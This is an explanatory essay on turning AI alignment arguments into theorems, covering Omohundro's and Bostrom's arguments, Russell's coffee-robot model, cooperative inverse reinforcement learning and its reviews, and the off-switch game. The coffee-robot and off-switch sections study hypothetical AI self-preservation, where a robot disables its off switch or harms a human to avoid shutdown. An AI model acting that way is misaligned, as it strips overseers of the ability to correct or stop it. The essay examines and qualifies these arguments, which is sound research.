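# Turning AI alignment arguments into theorems for machine learning conferences

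## What a formal argument is and what conference reviewers judge

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and of what may happen when capable systems pursue something else. Its best-known arguments about danger came from talks, philosophy papers and essays rather than machine learning research, and were made in ordinary prose with a few thought experiments. Between 2016 and 2022, several of them appeared at the large AI conferences as definitions, theorems and proofs. A 2016 paper treated the alignment of a robot with its user as a cooperative game, a 2017 paper analysed a robot with an off switch, and papers from 2021 and 2022 proved results about when optimal behaviour includes seeking power.

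Formalizing an informal argument means restating it as explicit definitions and assumptions, then proving a conclusion from them. This is meant to let readers who dislike the conclusion check how the author reached it. But authors may end up proving whatever their definitions make provable and lose the original claim.

### Two arguments in plain words

The argument about shutdown goes back to AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which described drives in advanced goal-seeking systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. The standard illustration comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play if someone turns it off. Any action that leads to shutdown therefore scores very low by the robot's own measure, and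 the robot will act to prevent it. The argument assumes only that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so it doesn't depend on chess or on whether engineers built the robot from neural networks or theorem provers.

Omohundro's reason for expecting real systems to be so single-minded came from economics. The expected utility theorem implies that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro thought a system able to improve itself would find such flaws and remove them. His argument therefore drew on a theorem, but the steps from the theorem to the chess robot were informal prose. In *The Basic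 AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while audience members at his lectures had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider idea instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His most far-reaching example is acquiring resources, because an agent with mature technology could use space, time, matter and free energy for almost any goal. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recount them, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about.

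Bostrom qualified this thesis more than people who repeat it usually do. His argument for self-preservation covers goals that extend into the future, and concludes only that agents would care about survival "to some degree". An agent without cheap technology, or one whose rivals have already taken the available resources, may find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile. We also can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it has a reason to gain resources. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the thesis hard to test. Its key terms ("wide range", "many", "likely") describe quantities without giving numbers, so a critic who thinks the range is narrow can't calculate whether it is.

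### The exchange of September 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook thread that is the best record of how this affects a dispute. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had posted an opinion piece he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution is for the robot to press the button, even though it was designed with no hatred or survival instinct. Russell added that nobody could answer this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

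LeCun answered with five points, none of which disputes Russell's mathematics. He argued that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer, he said, would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, and only an incompetent one would leave no way to add them later. He also argued that physical attack can stop even a very intelligent machine, and that a second machine built solely to neutralize the first would beat it if the two had similar computing power.

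Zador seemed to dispute this. He questioned whether switching off the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around the switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing is optimal were "close to a set of measure 0", mathematical language for a vanishingly small share. Russell replied that the solution was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and compared the objection to denying that 2+2=4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the problem to finding X and Y that add up to 4. He likened the killer coffee robot to choosing X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution but hardly a natural one.

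Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who was trying to keep the peace, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. That describes the mood fairly, though the figure was Bengio's guess. Nobody had specified the set of scenarios over which Zador's "measure" was defined, and that was the only part of the disagreement where the two sides might have found something to calculate.

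### A kitchen with a switch

Russell's model was a Markov decision process, or MDP, the basic object of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021) has a compact definition. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which attaches a number to each state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

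$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r(X_t)\;\Big|\;X_1=s\right]$$

Here X_t is the state at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is the discount rate (or discount factor), with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

A milder version of Russell's kitchen shows how the pieces work. The robot starts with no coffee. It can walk straight to the machine in one step, with a 10% chance that someone permanently switches the robot off on the way. Or it can spend one step disabling its off switch and fetch the coffee safely on the next. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the coffee and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, going straight is worth 0.9γ and disabling the switch first is worth γ². The optimal policy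 disables the switch at γ = 0.99, where these values are 0.891 and about 0.980, but not at γ = 0.8, where they are 0.72 and 0.64.

If the chance of a switch-off is p, disabling the switch is the better choice exactly when γ is greater than 1 − p. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if pressing the button takes no time and has no other downside for the robot. He may well have meant that, but he didn't say so, and nobody in the thread asked. The model also supports LeCun's first reply, because once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reward left to protect and the switch no longer matters.

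*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), defines inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Suppose an observer watches the robot disable its switch and then fetch coffee. A reward for coffee would explain this, at a high enough γ, but so would a reward for disabling switches. The same reward in every state would also explain it, since every policy would then be equally good. Mario Martin, in his lecture slides, calls this the degenerate solution, which explains any behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine which reward the robot is pursuing. This ambiguity is part of the background to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the 2016 game in which only the human knows the reward at the start.

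### Three steps, and how each can fail

Using a theorem to get from an informal argument to a claim about real AI takes three steps. Translation is choosing mathematical objects to stand for informal notions such as "power" or "switching off". Derivation is proving the theorem from definitions and assumptions. Interpretation is inferring something about real AI systems from the theorem. These steps resemble the three parts into which the philosopher R.I.G. Hughes divided scientific modelling, which he called denotation, demonstration and interpretation. He developed his account from Galileo's use of a geometric figure to solve a problem about motion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* classes Hughes's account among the deflationary and pragmatic ones, as opposed to those that look for a structural likeness between a model and its object.

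The coffee argument fits on three lines:

1. The robot gets reward only for delivering coffee.
2. A robot that someone has switched off delivers no coffee.
3. So a robot that can disable its switch will disable it.

A calculation can contain no mistake and still mispredict what a real robot does, because the model doesn't match the robot's situation. In the kitchen example, "off" stood for destruction, a state the robot could never leave. If the real switch only pauses the robot for one step before it carries on to the coffee, going straight to the coffee is worth 0.9γ + 0.1γ². That is more than γ², the value of disabling the switch first, at every discount rate below 1, so a robot following an optimal policy would leave its switch alone.

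The derivation fails if someone argues that disabling is always optimal because certain coffee beats a 90% chance of coffee. This argument leaves out the extra step that disabling takes, and its conclusion is false at γ = 0.8, even though the definitions are fine and the robot may be just the kind of machine they describe. Checking the proof is a good way to find errors like this.

Even if the model fits the kitchen and the proof is correct, line 3 can still be wrong about an actual robot. The theorem is about optimal policies, while the robot is the result of training, during which it may never have had a chance to try the switch. This is a failure of interpretation. LeCun raised a version of it late in the thread, when he wrote that systems of the day learn in advance to optimize an objective and then carry out the task "with no regards to the objective".

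In the 2019 quarrel, Russell, Zador and LeCun seem to have been arguing about different steps. Russell was defending the derivation. Zador was attacking the translation, since Russell's model had no state in which humans retaliate. LeCun was mostly attacking the interpretation, on the grounds that nobody would build the machine the theorem describes. Each could be right about his own step, which is roughly why the thread resolved nothing.

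More mathematics does not automatically fix this. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a later draft by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, applies decision theory to Bostrom's thesis and concludes that, for an agent with randomly selected desires, most of the items on Bostrom's list are not convergent means. Whether that refutes Bostrom depends on whether the choices in Gallow's models resemble gaining resources or staying switched on. Checking the algebra won't answer that, because it is a question about how the thesis was translated into mathematics.

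### What reviewers are there to judge

At a machine learning conference, anonymous reviewers check all this under a deadline. The two conferences whose rules matter most are ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which was called NIPS until 2018. Their 2026 instructions are the most recent guidance on what reviewers should look for, but the alignment papers of 2016 to 2022 were reviewed under earlier versions.

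ICML's call for papers requires authors to support every claim with reproducible experiments, sound theoretical analysis or both. Reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. For a theoretical paper, soundness depends on whether the proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest result can be fully sound and an exciting idea is held to the same standard of rigour. NeurIPS uses nearly the same four criteria, but calls soundness "quality" and presentation "clarity".

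For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS also began asking authors to choose a contribution type, one of which is Theory (NeurIPS, 2026). The review form is the same for every type, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently. For theory papers, correctness comes first, though NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. Experiments are not required. A new definition or framework can count as significant in itself, including a definition of power. Reviewers are asked to weigh a paper's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". An agent with an optimal policy in a finite MDP is about as standard an assumption as reinforcement learning theory has, so a reviewer could accept it without asking whether any AI system resembles such an agent.

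Authors must also fill in a checklist. For each theoretical result, NeurIPS asks whether the paper gives the full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof. It also asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, and how robust the results are if the assumptions fail. However, the guidance on claims lets authors include "aspirational goals as motivation" as long as they make clear that the paper does not attain them. An alignment paper can present its safety claim as such a goal, and reviewers may then approve the theorem without judging the safety claim that motivated it.

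NeurIPS allows nine pages of content and ICML eight, with one more page at each after acceptance. Proofs can go in an appendix, which has no page limit, but reviewers at both conferences may decline to read it, and the NeurIPS template calls it "optional reading". On ICML's five-point confidence scale, a reviewer can choose 3, "fairly confident", which is defined as meaning that the mathematics may not have been carefully checked. A published theorem has passed a real test, but acceptance doesn't guarantee that three reviewers followed the whole proof.

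An argument in prose can be submitted as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not present a new theorem or experiment. Both conferences review position papers on a separate track. ICML reviewers rate how well the paper supports its position, its significance, its potential for discussion, the clarity of its argument and its treatment of related work. Authors must include a section on credible opposing views. Reviewers are told not to comment on whether they agree with the position.

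### When an argument is reviewable

For the purpose of comparing these papers with the essays behind them, an argument is reviewable if a critic can find a faulty assumption or step, reviewers engage with the safety claim itself, and later work can narrow or overturn the result.

In 2019, informal argument did worst at locating the fault. Zador came close when he picked out the word "optimal". But nobody had written down the robot's actions, their costs or the chance of retaliation, so Russell could reply that the behavior was optimal in the model he had in mind. In the kitchen model, a critic can see that no transition leads out of "off" and ask why.

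A paper's mathematics doesn't determine whether reviewers engage with its safety claim. If a review praises the proofs and asks for a larger experiment but doesn't discuss the claim about AI, that is evidence that the reviewer assessed the theorem but not the argument. Outsiders can often check this, since both conferences now publish the reviews of accepted papers.

Two later corrections to Russell's argument each took a line of algebra. The condition that γ exceed 1 − p narrows his "however small", and the conclusion fails for switches that only pause the robot. Bostrom's thesis is much harder to correct in this way, because anyone who produces a goal that gives an agent no use for extra resources can expect to be told that it lies outside the "wide range" of goals the thesis covers.

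## The 2016 model of value alignment as a cooperative game, and its reviews

The earliest of these conference papers offers a remedy for the danger rather than a proof that it exists. Russell's coffee robot goes wrong because its designer gave it a fixed goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell coauthored, proposes a robot whose only objective is to maximize the human's reward, but which starts out unsure what that reward is. The paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine we can't interfere with, and cites Bostrom on the long-term stakes.

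In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person, infers what she values and pursues it. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two flaws in using this method for value alignment. The first is that a robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximize her reward instead. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the robot can only observe. Making coffee as usual while it watches may be a poor way to teach it. The person might do better to explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and let the robot try.

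### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has a human H, a robot R and the following parts:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^{H},A^{R}\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

- S is the set of world states.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. Only the human sees which one is real.
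- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, and both players receive it.
- P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.
- γ is the discount rate.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only P₀, which serves as its prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. θ never changes, and the robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the robot learns about θ by watching the human.

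The model uses the reward to translate the informal argument into mathematics. "Aligned" means that the two players have the same reward function, and "not knowing what people want" means not knowing θ. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" points out that nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the shared reward. An optimal pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. It represents the best the two could do if they could agree on a plan before the human sees θ, which the paper distinguishes from what a real person and a real robot would manage.

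### Two players reduced to one

General algorithms for planning with two players who know different things take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper's first theorem reduces a CIRL game to a problem with a single decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP whose agent can't see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with each observation.

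The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything public but not θ. At each step the coordinator issues an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human, which is a table of what she should do for each possible θ. She then takes the action listed for her own θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a shared kitchen where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. One such table is "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup". If she then puts out bread, the coordinator learns that she wants the sandwich.

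By Theorem 1, this POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game it contains a policy that earns the same total reward. As a corollary, there is an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's policy depends only on those two and θ itself.

The drawback is the number of tables, which gives the coordinator |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| actions to choose from. In the kitchen, each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 actions, and ten give about 4.2 million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that the reduced problem might still be very challenging.

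### When teaching beats demonstrating

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" then uses the game to examine a standard assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, which it calls demonstration by expert. The assumption is that the person acts as an expert would with no robot around. The counterexample is a small game about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

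An expert working alone makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. A robot that expects this will see two staples, conclude that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and make 90 more. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly better:

| Human makes | Her items are worth | Robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
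|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Her best rule is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. This illustrates Theorem 3, which states that in some games the human's best response to a robot that assumes expert demonstrations is to stop giving them.

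The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one the stakes are small. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's rule earns 69 and the teacher's rule about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%. A more troubling case appeared ten years later. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, had a human and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes from blocks. At a certain point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the shape the human wants, while for the other shape either the side or the top will do. A robot that assumes expert demonstrations and sees a block go on the side therefore raises its belief in the right shape from b to at most

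$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b starts below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. Making the human more rational doesn't help, since the formula is already for a human who never errs. A robot that expects her to choose moves to communicate can avoid this limit, because it takes the side placement as a deliberate signal.

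The 2016 paper also tested teaching in simulation. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, and the robot, running a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, steers itself for the second half. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights. The simulated expert walks to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. The simulated teacher chooses a path τ that maximizes

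$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_{\theta}-\phi(\tau)\rVert^{2}$$

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes showing the robot a mix of features φ(τ) that differs from φ_θ, the mix the robot would expect from someone with these preferences. The parameter η sets the size of the penalty. In practice, this teacher visits several good areas.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, over 500 random choices of θ. With 3 features, regret averaged 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after a teaching one. With 10 features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. The effect is large, but both demonstrators were programs, and the teaching program knew what algorithm the robot was running. The paper also says the gap was especially large with 10 features, but its figures hardly support this.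 The difference in regret was 11.8 with 10 features and 11.1 with 3, and the gap shrank on the paper's two other measures.

### Four reviews

NIPS (2016) accepted the paper and published four reviews of it. All four reviewers chose the confidence level "read it all; understood it all reasonably well".

Reviewer 1 found the model novel but wanted real experimental results before believing that it worked in practice. The reviewer also asked whether expert demonstration fails in the office-supply example because the human and the robot have different abilities. That is why it fails there. If both players chose once from the same options with the same payoffs, the robot could copy the human. Every θ that would lead an expert to her choice would also make that choice best for the robot, so she would have nothing to gain by teaching. But different abilities aren't the only possible cause, since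 teaching also helped in the grid experiment, where both players have the same moves.

Two reviewers were unimpressed by the mathematics. Reviewer 2 liked the unifying framework but called the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". Reviewer 3 wrote that the theory "did not seem particularly deep" and that the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the model was. Reviewer 3 also wanted a motivating example well before page 6 and more real-world scenarios. The paper had mentioned King Midas as a warning about misstated wishes, and Reviewer 3 asked for a fuller account because some readers might not know the story. None of the four reviewers came closer to discussing the safety argument than Reviewer 3 did in that request.

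Reviewer 4 was the harshest, calling the overall contribution "doubtful". The reviewer questioned whether the expert-demonstration assumption would hold in practice, which is an odd complaint because the paper itself attacks that assumption. The reviewer also faulted both main proofs, calling the proof of Theorem 1 "either wrong or not clear enough".

Together, the reviewers looked at more than the derivation. Reviewer 2 found it strange that both players know the distribution that θ comes from, and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's own belief. This objection to how the model translates value alignment into a game matters for safety, because a robot whose prior gives the true θ no probability can never learn it. Reviewer 4 asked what kind of cooperation the game was meant to represent. Reviewers 1 and 3 also questioned the model's interpretation, but they asked whether it would be useful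 for robots and their users.

The four reviewers assessed the game as a model of human–robot teaching and did not discuss whether it captures the danger from advanced AI. None of them asked whether uncertainty about θ would keep a very capable system safe, or how an engineer could make a machine's reward depend on something only a human knows. The paper contained little about safety for them to discuss. Its claims about the future of AI are in the introduction and the closing lines, which recommend machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". None of the three theorems proves such convergence.

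The four reviews don't show what the reviewers thought of the paper's motivation. They may have agreed with it, thought it irrelevant, or considered it outside their job to judge. It is also unclear why the conference accepted a paper with such lukewarm comments, because the published record has no scores, author reply or discussion among the reviewers. Nobody submitted the same argument in prose for comparison. This was also only one of more than 2,400 submissions that year, which were handled by more than 3,000 reviewers, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017).

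### Was the disputed proof wrong?

Reviewer 4 objected to one sentence in the proof of Theorem 1, "R can also simulate C", where C is the coordinator. The reviewer thought this contradicted the definition of the coordinator, whose actions include a decision rule for the human. Presumably the reviewer worried that the robot can't work out that decision rule without knowing θ.

The proof still holds, because a decision rule is a table of what the human would do for each θ, and writing out the table doesn't require knowing which row applies. The robot sees the same public history as the coordinator, so if it knows the coordinator's policy, it can compute both instructions, follow its own and use the human's to interpret what she does next.

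The sentence also serves a different purpose from the one its position suggests. Theorem 1 as stated requires only that the coordinator can reproduce anything the two players do. The sentence covers the reverse direction, that the players can simulate the coordinator, which is needed to turn the coordinator's best policy back into a plan for two separate players. This direction has a small gap if the coordinator randomizes, because the players would have to draw the same random numbers. The gap doesn't affect optimal play, since a discounted POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. The theorem was therefore sound, and "not clear enough" was a fair description of its proof, which took a few lines.

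The same reviewer wrote that the proof of Theorem 3 was not mathematically sound, without saying where it failed. The arithmetic is right, but one step is not fully justified. An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the robot should believe after seeing it. The proof assumes the natural answer, that θ is 0.5. If the robot instead responded to one of each by making 90 staples, the human would have no reason to deviate and the counterexample would fail. Giving θ = 0.5 a small positive probability in the prior fixes this without changing either threshold.

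The preprint record for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists revisions on 12 November 2016, about three weeks before the conference, and on 17 February 2024, with no reason given for either. Later work did not depend on the 2024 revision, since Malik and colleagues had already restated the reduction in 2018 and built a faster method on it.

### Building assistants on the game

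Malik and colleagues noticed that the human knows everything relevant, so for each plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate how she would respond under each θ instead of searching through all the possible tables. This reduces the number of actions from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|, or from 4.2 million to 4 in the ten-recipe kitchen. They proved that the plan is still optimal. Their method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided her probability of choosing an action depends on its value, whereas the 2016 reduction assumed perfect rationality.

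*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) changes the game by giving the robot several humans with different payoffs. People may then mislead the robot about their preferences to get a larger share of its help, a problem that can't arise when one person and one robot have the same reward.

For years, experiments used around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, ICML 2025) trained an assistant on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, but can't see the player's blueprint. Each correct block gives both of them +1 and each incorrect one −1. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, probably because early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lowered the reward. The paper's own algorithm separates predicting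 from acting. A neural network predicts the hidden blueprint and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as companies fine-tune chatbots on example answers, built 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed that after they broke one misplaced block, the new assistant broke others like it. Reviewer 1 had asked for something like this in 2016. The study did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to improve on, because the researchers thought it would be hard to apply in Minecraft.

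To build their Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues gave up part of the original model. They fixed a human policy in advance, using recordings of five people, and trained the assistant to respond to it. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made the human a player in their game, CIRL, so that she would have a reason to teach. They used this to distinguish it from an earlier game by Alan Fern and others, which treated the human as part of the environment. The simulated human in Minecraft can teach only as much as the recorded people did.

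Laidlaw and colleagues left history out of the human's policy, citing the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ. The 2016 corollary is weaker, since it also lets the human's policy depend on the robot's belief, and the stronger version is false in general. Suppose θ has four equally likely values, the world never changes, and the human can only press one of two buttons while the robot guesses θ. If she can take the robot's belief into account, her first press narrows four values to two and her second identifies θ. If she can't, she has to follow the same rule for every press, and two presses can't reliably tell four values apart. The error didn't affect the experiment, because they found that a model with memory predicted real players better and used one. A reader can find the error in minutes because the original result is stated precisely.

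Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train language models this way, treating chat messages as actions and a description of the user's task as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that needs no training. A language model lists what a user might mean by an ambiguous request and estimates how much better its answer would be if it asked first. It asks only when that gain outweighs the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Another language model, again with a fixed policy, simulated the users. General-purpose reasoning models did worse, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

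Theorists have also studied how hard the two-player problem is to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games that the players can solve in one round of responding to each other, but described the general problem as intractable. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues studied a human and an assistant who play repeatedly while the human's preferences change. They gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee: over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

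The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. In each round she must run a planner that chooses policies for both players, then follow the one chosen for her while the assistant learns to respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2016, warning that it may not be feasible to program both players to follow an agreed policy.

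## The off-switch game and the theorems that narrowed it

The 2016 game gave a robot a reason to learn what its user wants, but it had no off switch. The same four researchers added one in a second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) published in 2017. They presented Omohundro's argument for self-preservation alongside the opposing view that a machine won't resist shutdown unless someone programs it to. For that view they cited a 2015 article about Facebook's AI expert, presumably LeCun. Their stated aim was "to explore the validity of these informal arguments", and they thought this required a formal decision problem.

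### One action and one switch

A robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room for its user. U is the value of that action to her. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, or tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

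| Robot's move | If she would allow the action | If she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs, so the best the robot can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging keeps both inequalities, so

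$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The difference between the two sides, which the paper calls Δ, is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone:

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\}$$

The first quantity in the brackets is the average harm she would prevent, and the second is the average benefit she would let through. If the robot gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly best. A robot already sure of the sign of U gains nothing by waiting, but it also loses nothing if the human is rational.

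The proof takes two lines, and most of the work is in translating the argument into a formal model. In Russell's coffee example, being switched off was a random hazard. If the human in the off-switch game pressed the button at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], and the robot would always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human's choice depend on U, so the robot can infer from being switched off that its plan was bad.

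They compared their theorem to an older one about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent can choose now, or first learn which of several events E has happened and then choose. If learning is free, and the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then

$$\sum_{E}p(E)\,\max_{f}\mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_{f}\mathbb{E}[f]$$

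where f ranges over the available actions. In the off-switch game, the human's answer is a free and perfectly accurate test of whether U is positive. Russell's own illustration, which Neth repeats, has a robot that thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10. Asking is worth 18, because she approves 60% of the time and the bookings she approves average 30.

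### How wrong can she be?

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a rational human to decide has an expected value of 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is worth −10.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability p, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

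$$0.6\times 10(1-p)-0.4\times 10p=6-10p$$

which is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4. Now make the robot more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Acting is worth 8, waiting is worth 9 − 10p, and the limit falls to 0.1. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot leans towards acting, the limit is simply the robot's own probability of being wrong. It will consult only someone who makes fewer mistakes than its best guess does.

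Sometimes this is what we'd want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

At β near 0 she is rational, and at very large β she is flipping a coin. With stakes of ±10, the error limits of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to β of about 24.7 and 4.6. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², their second theorem gives

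$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the button were pure chance. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U.

The proof sketches for this theorem and for a corollary about robots that know U both swap the positive and negative cases. Taken literally, the formula in the corollary's proof makes waiting look good however irrational the human is, which is the opposite of what the corollary states. The results are correct, and anyone who substitutes a number for U will notice the error.

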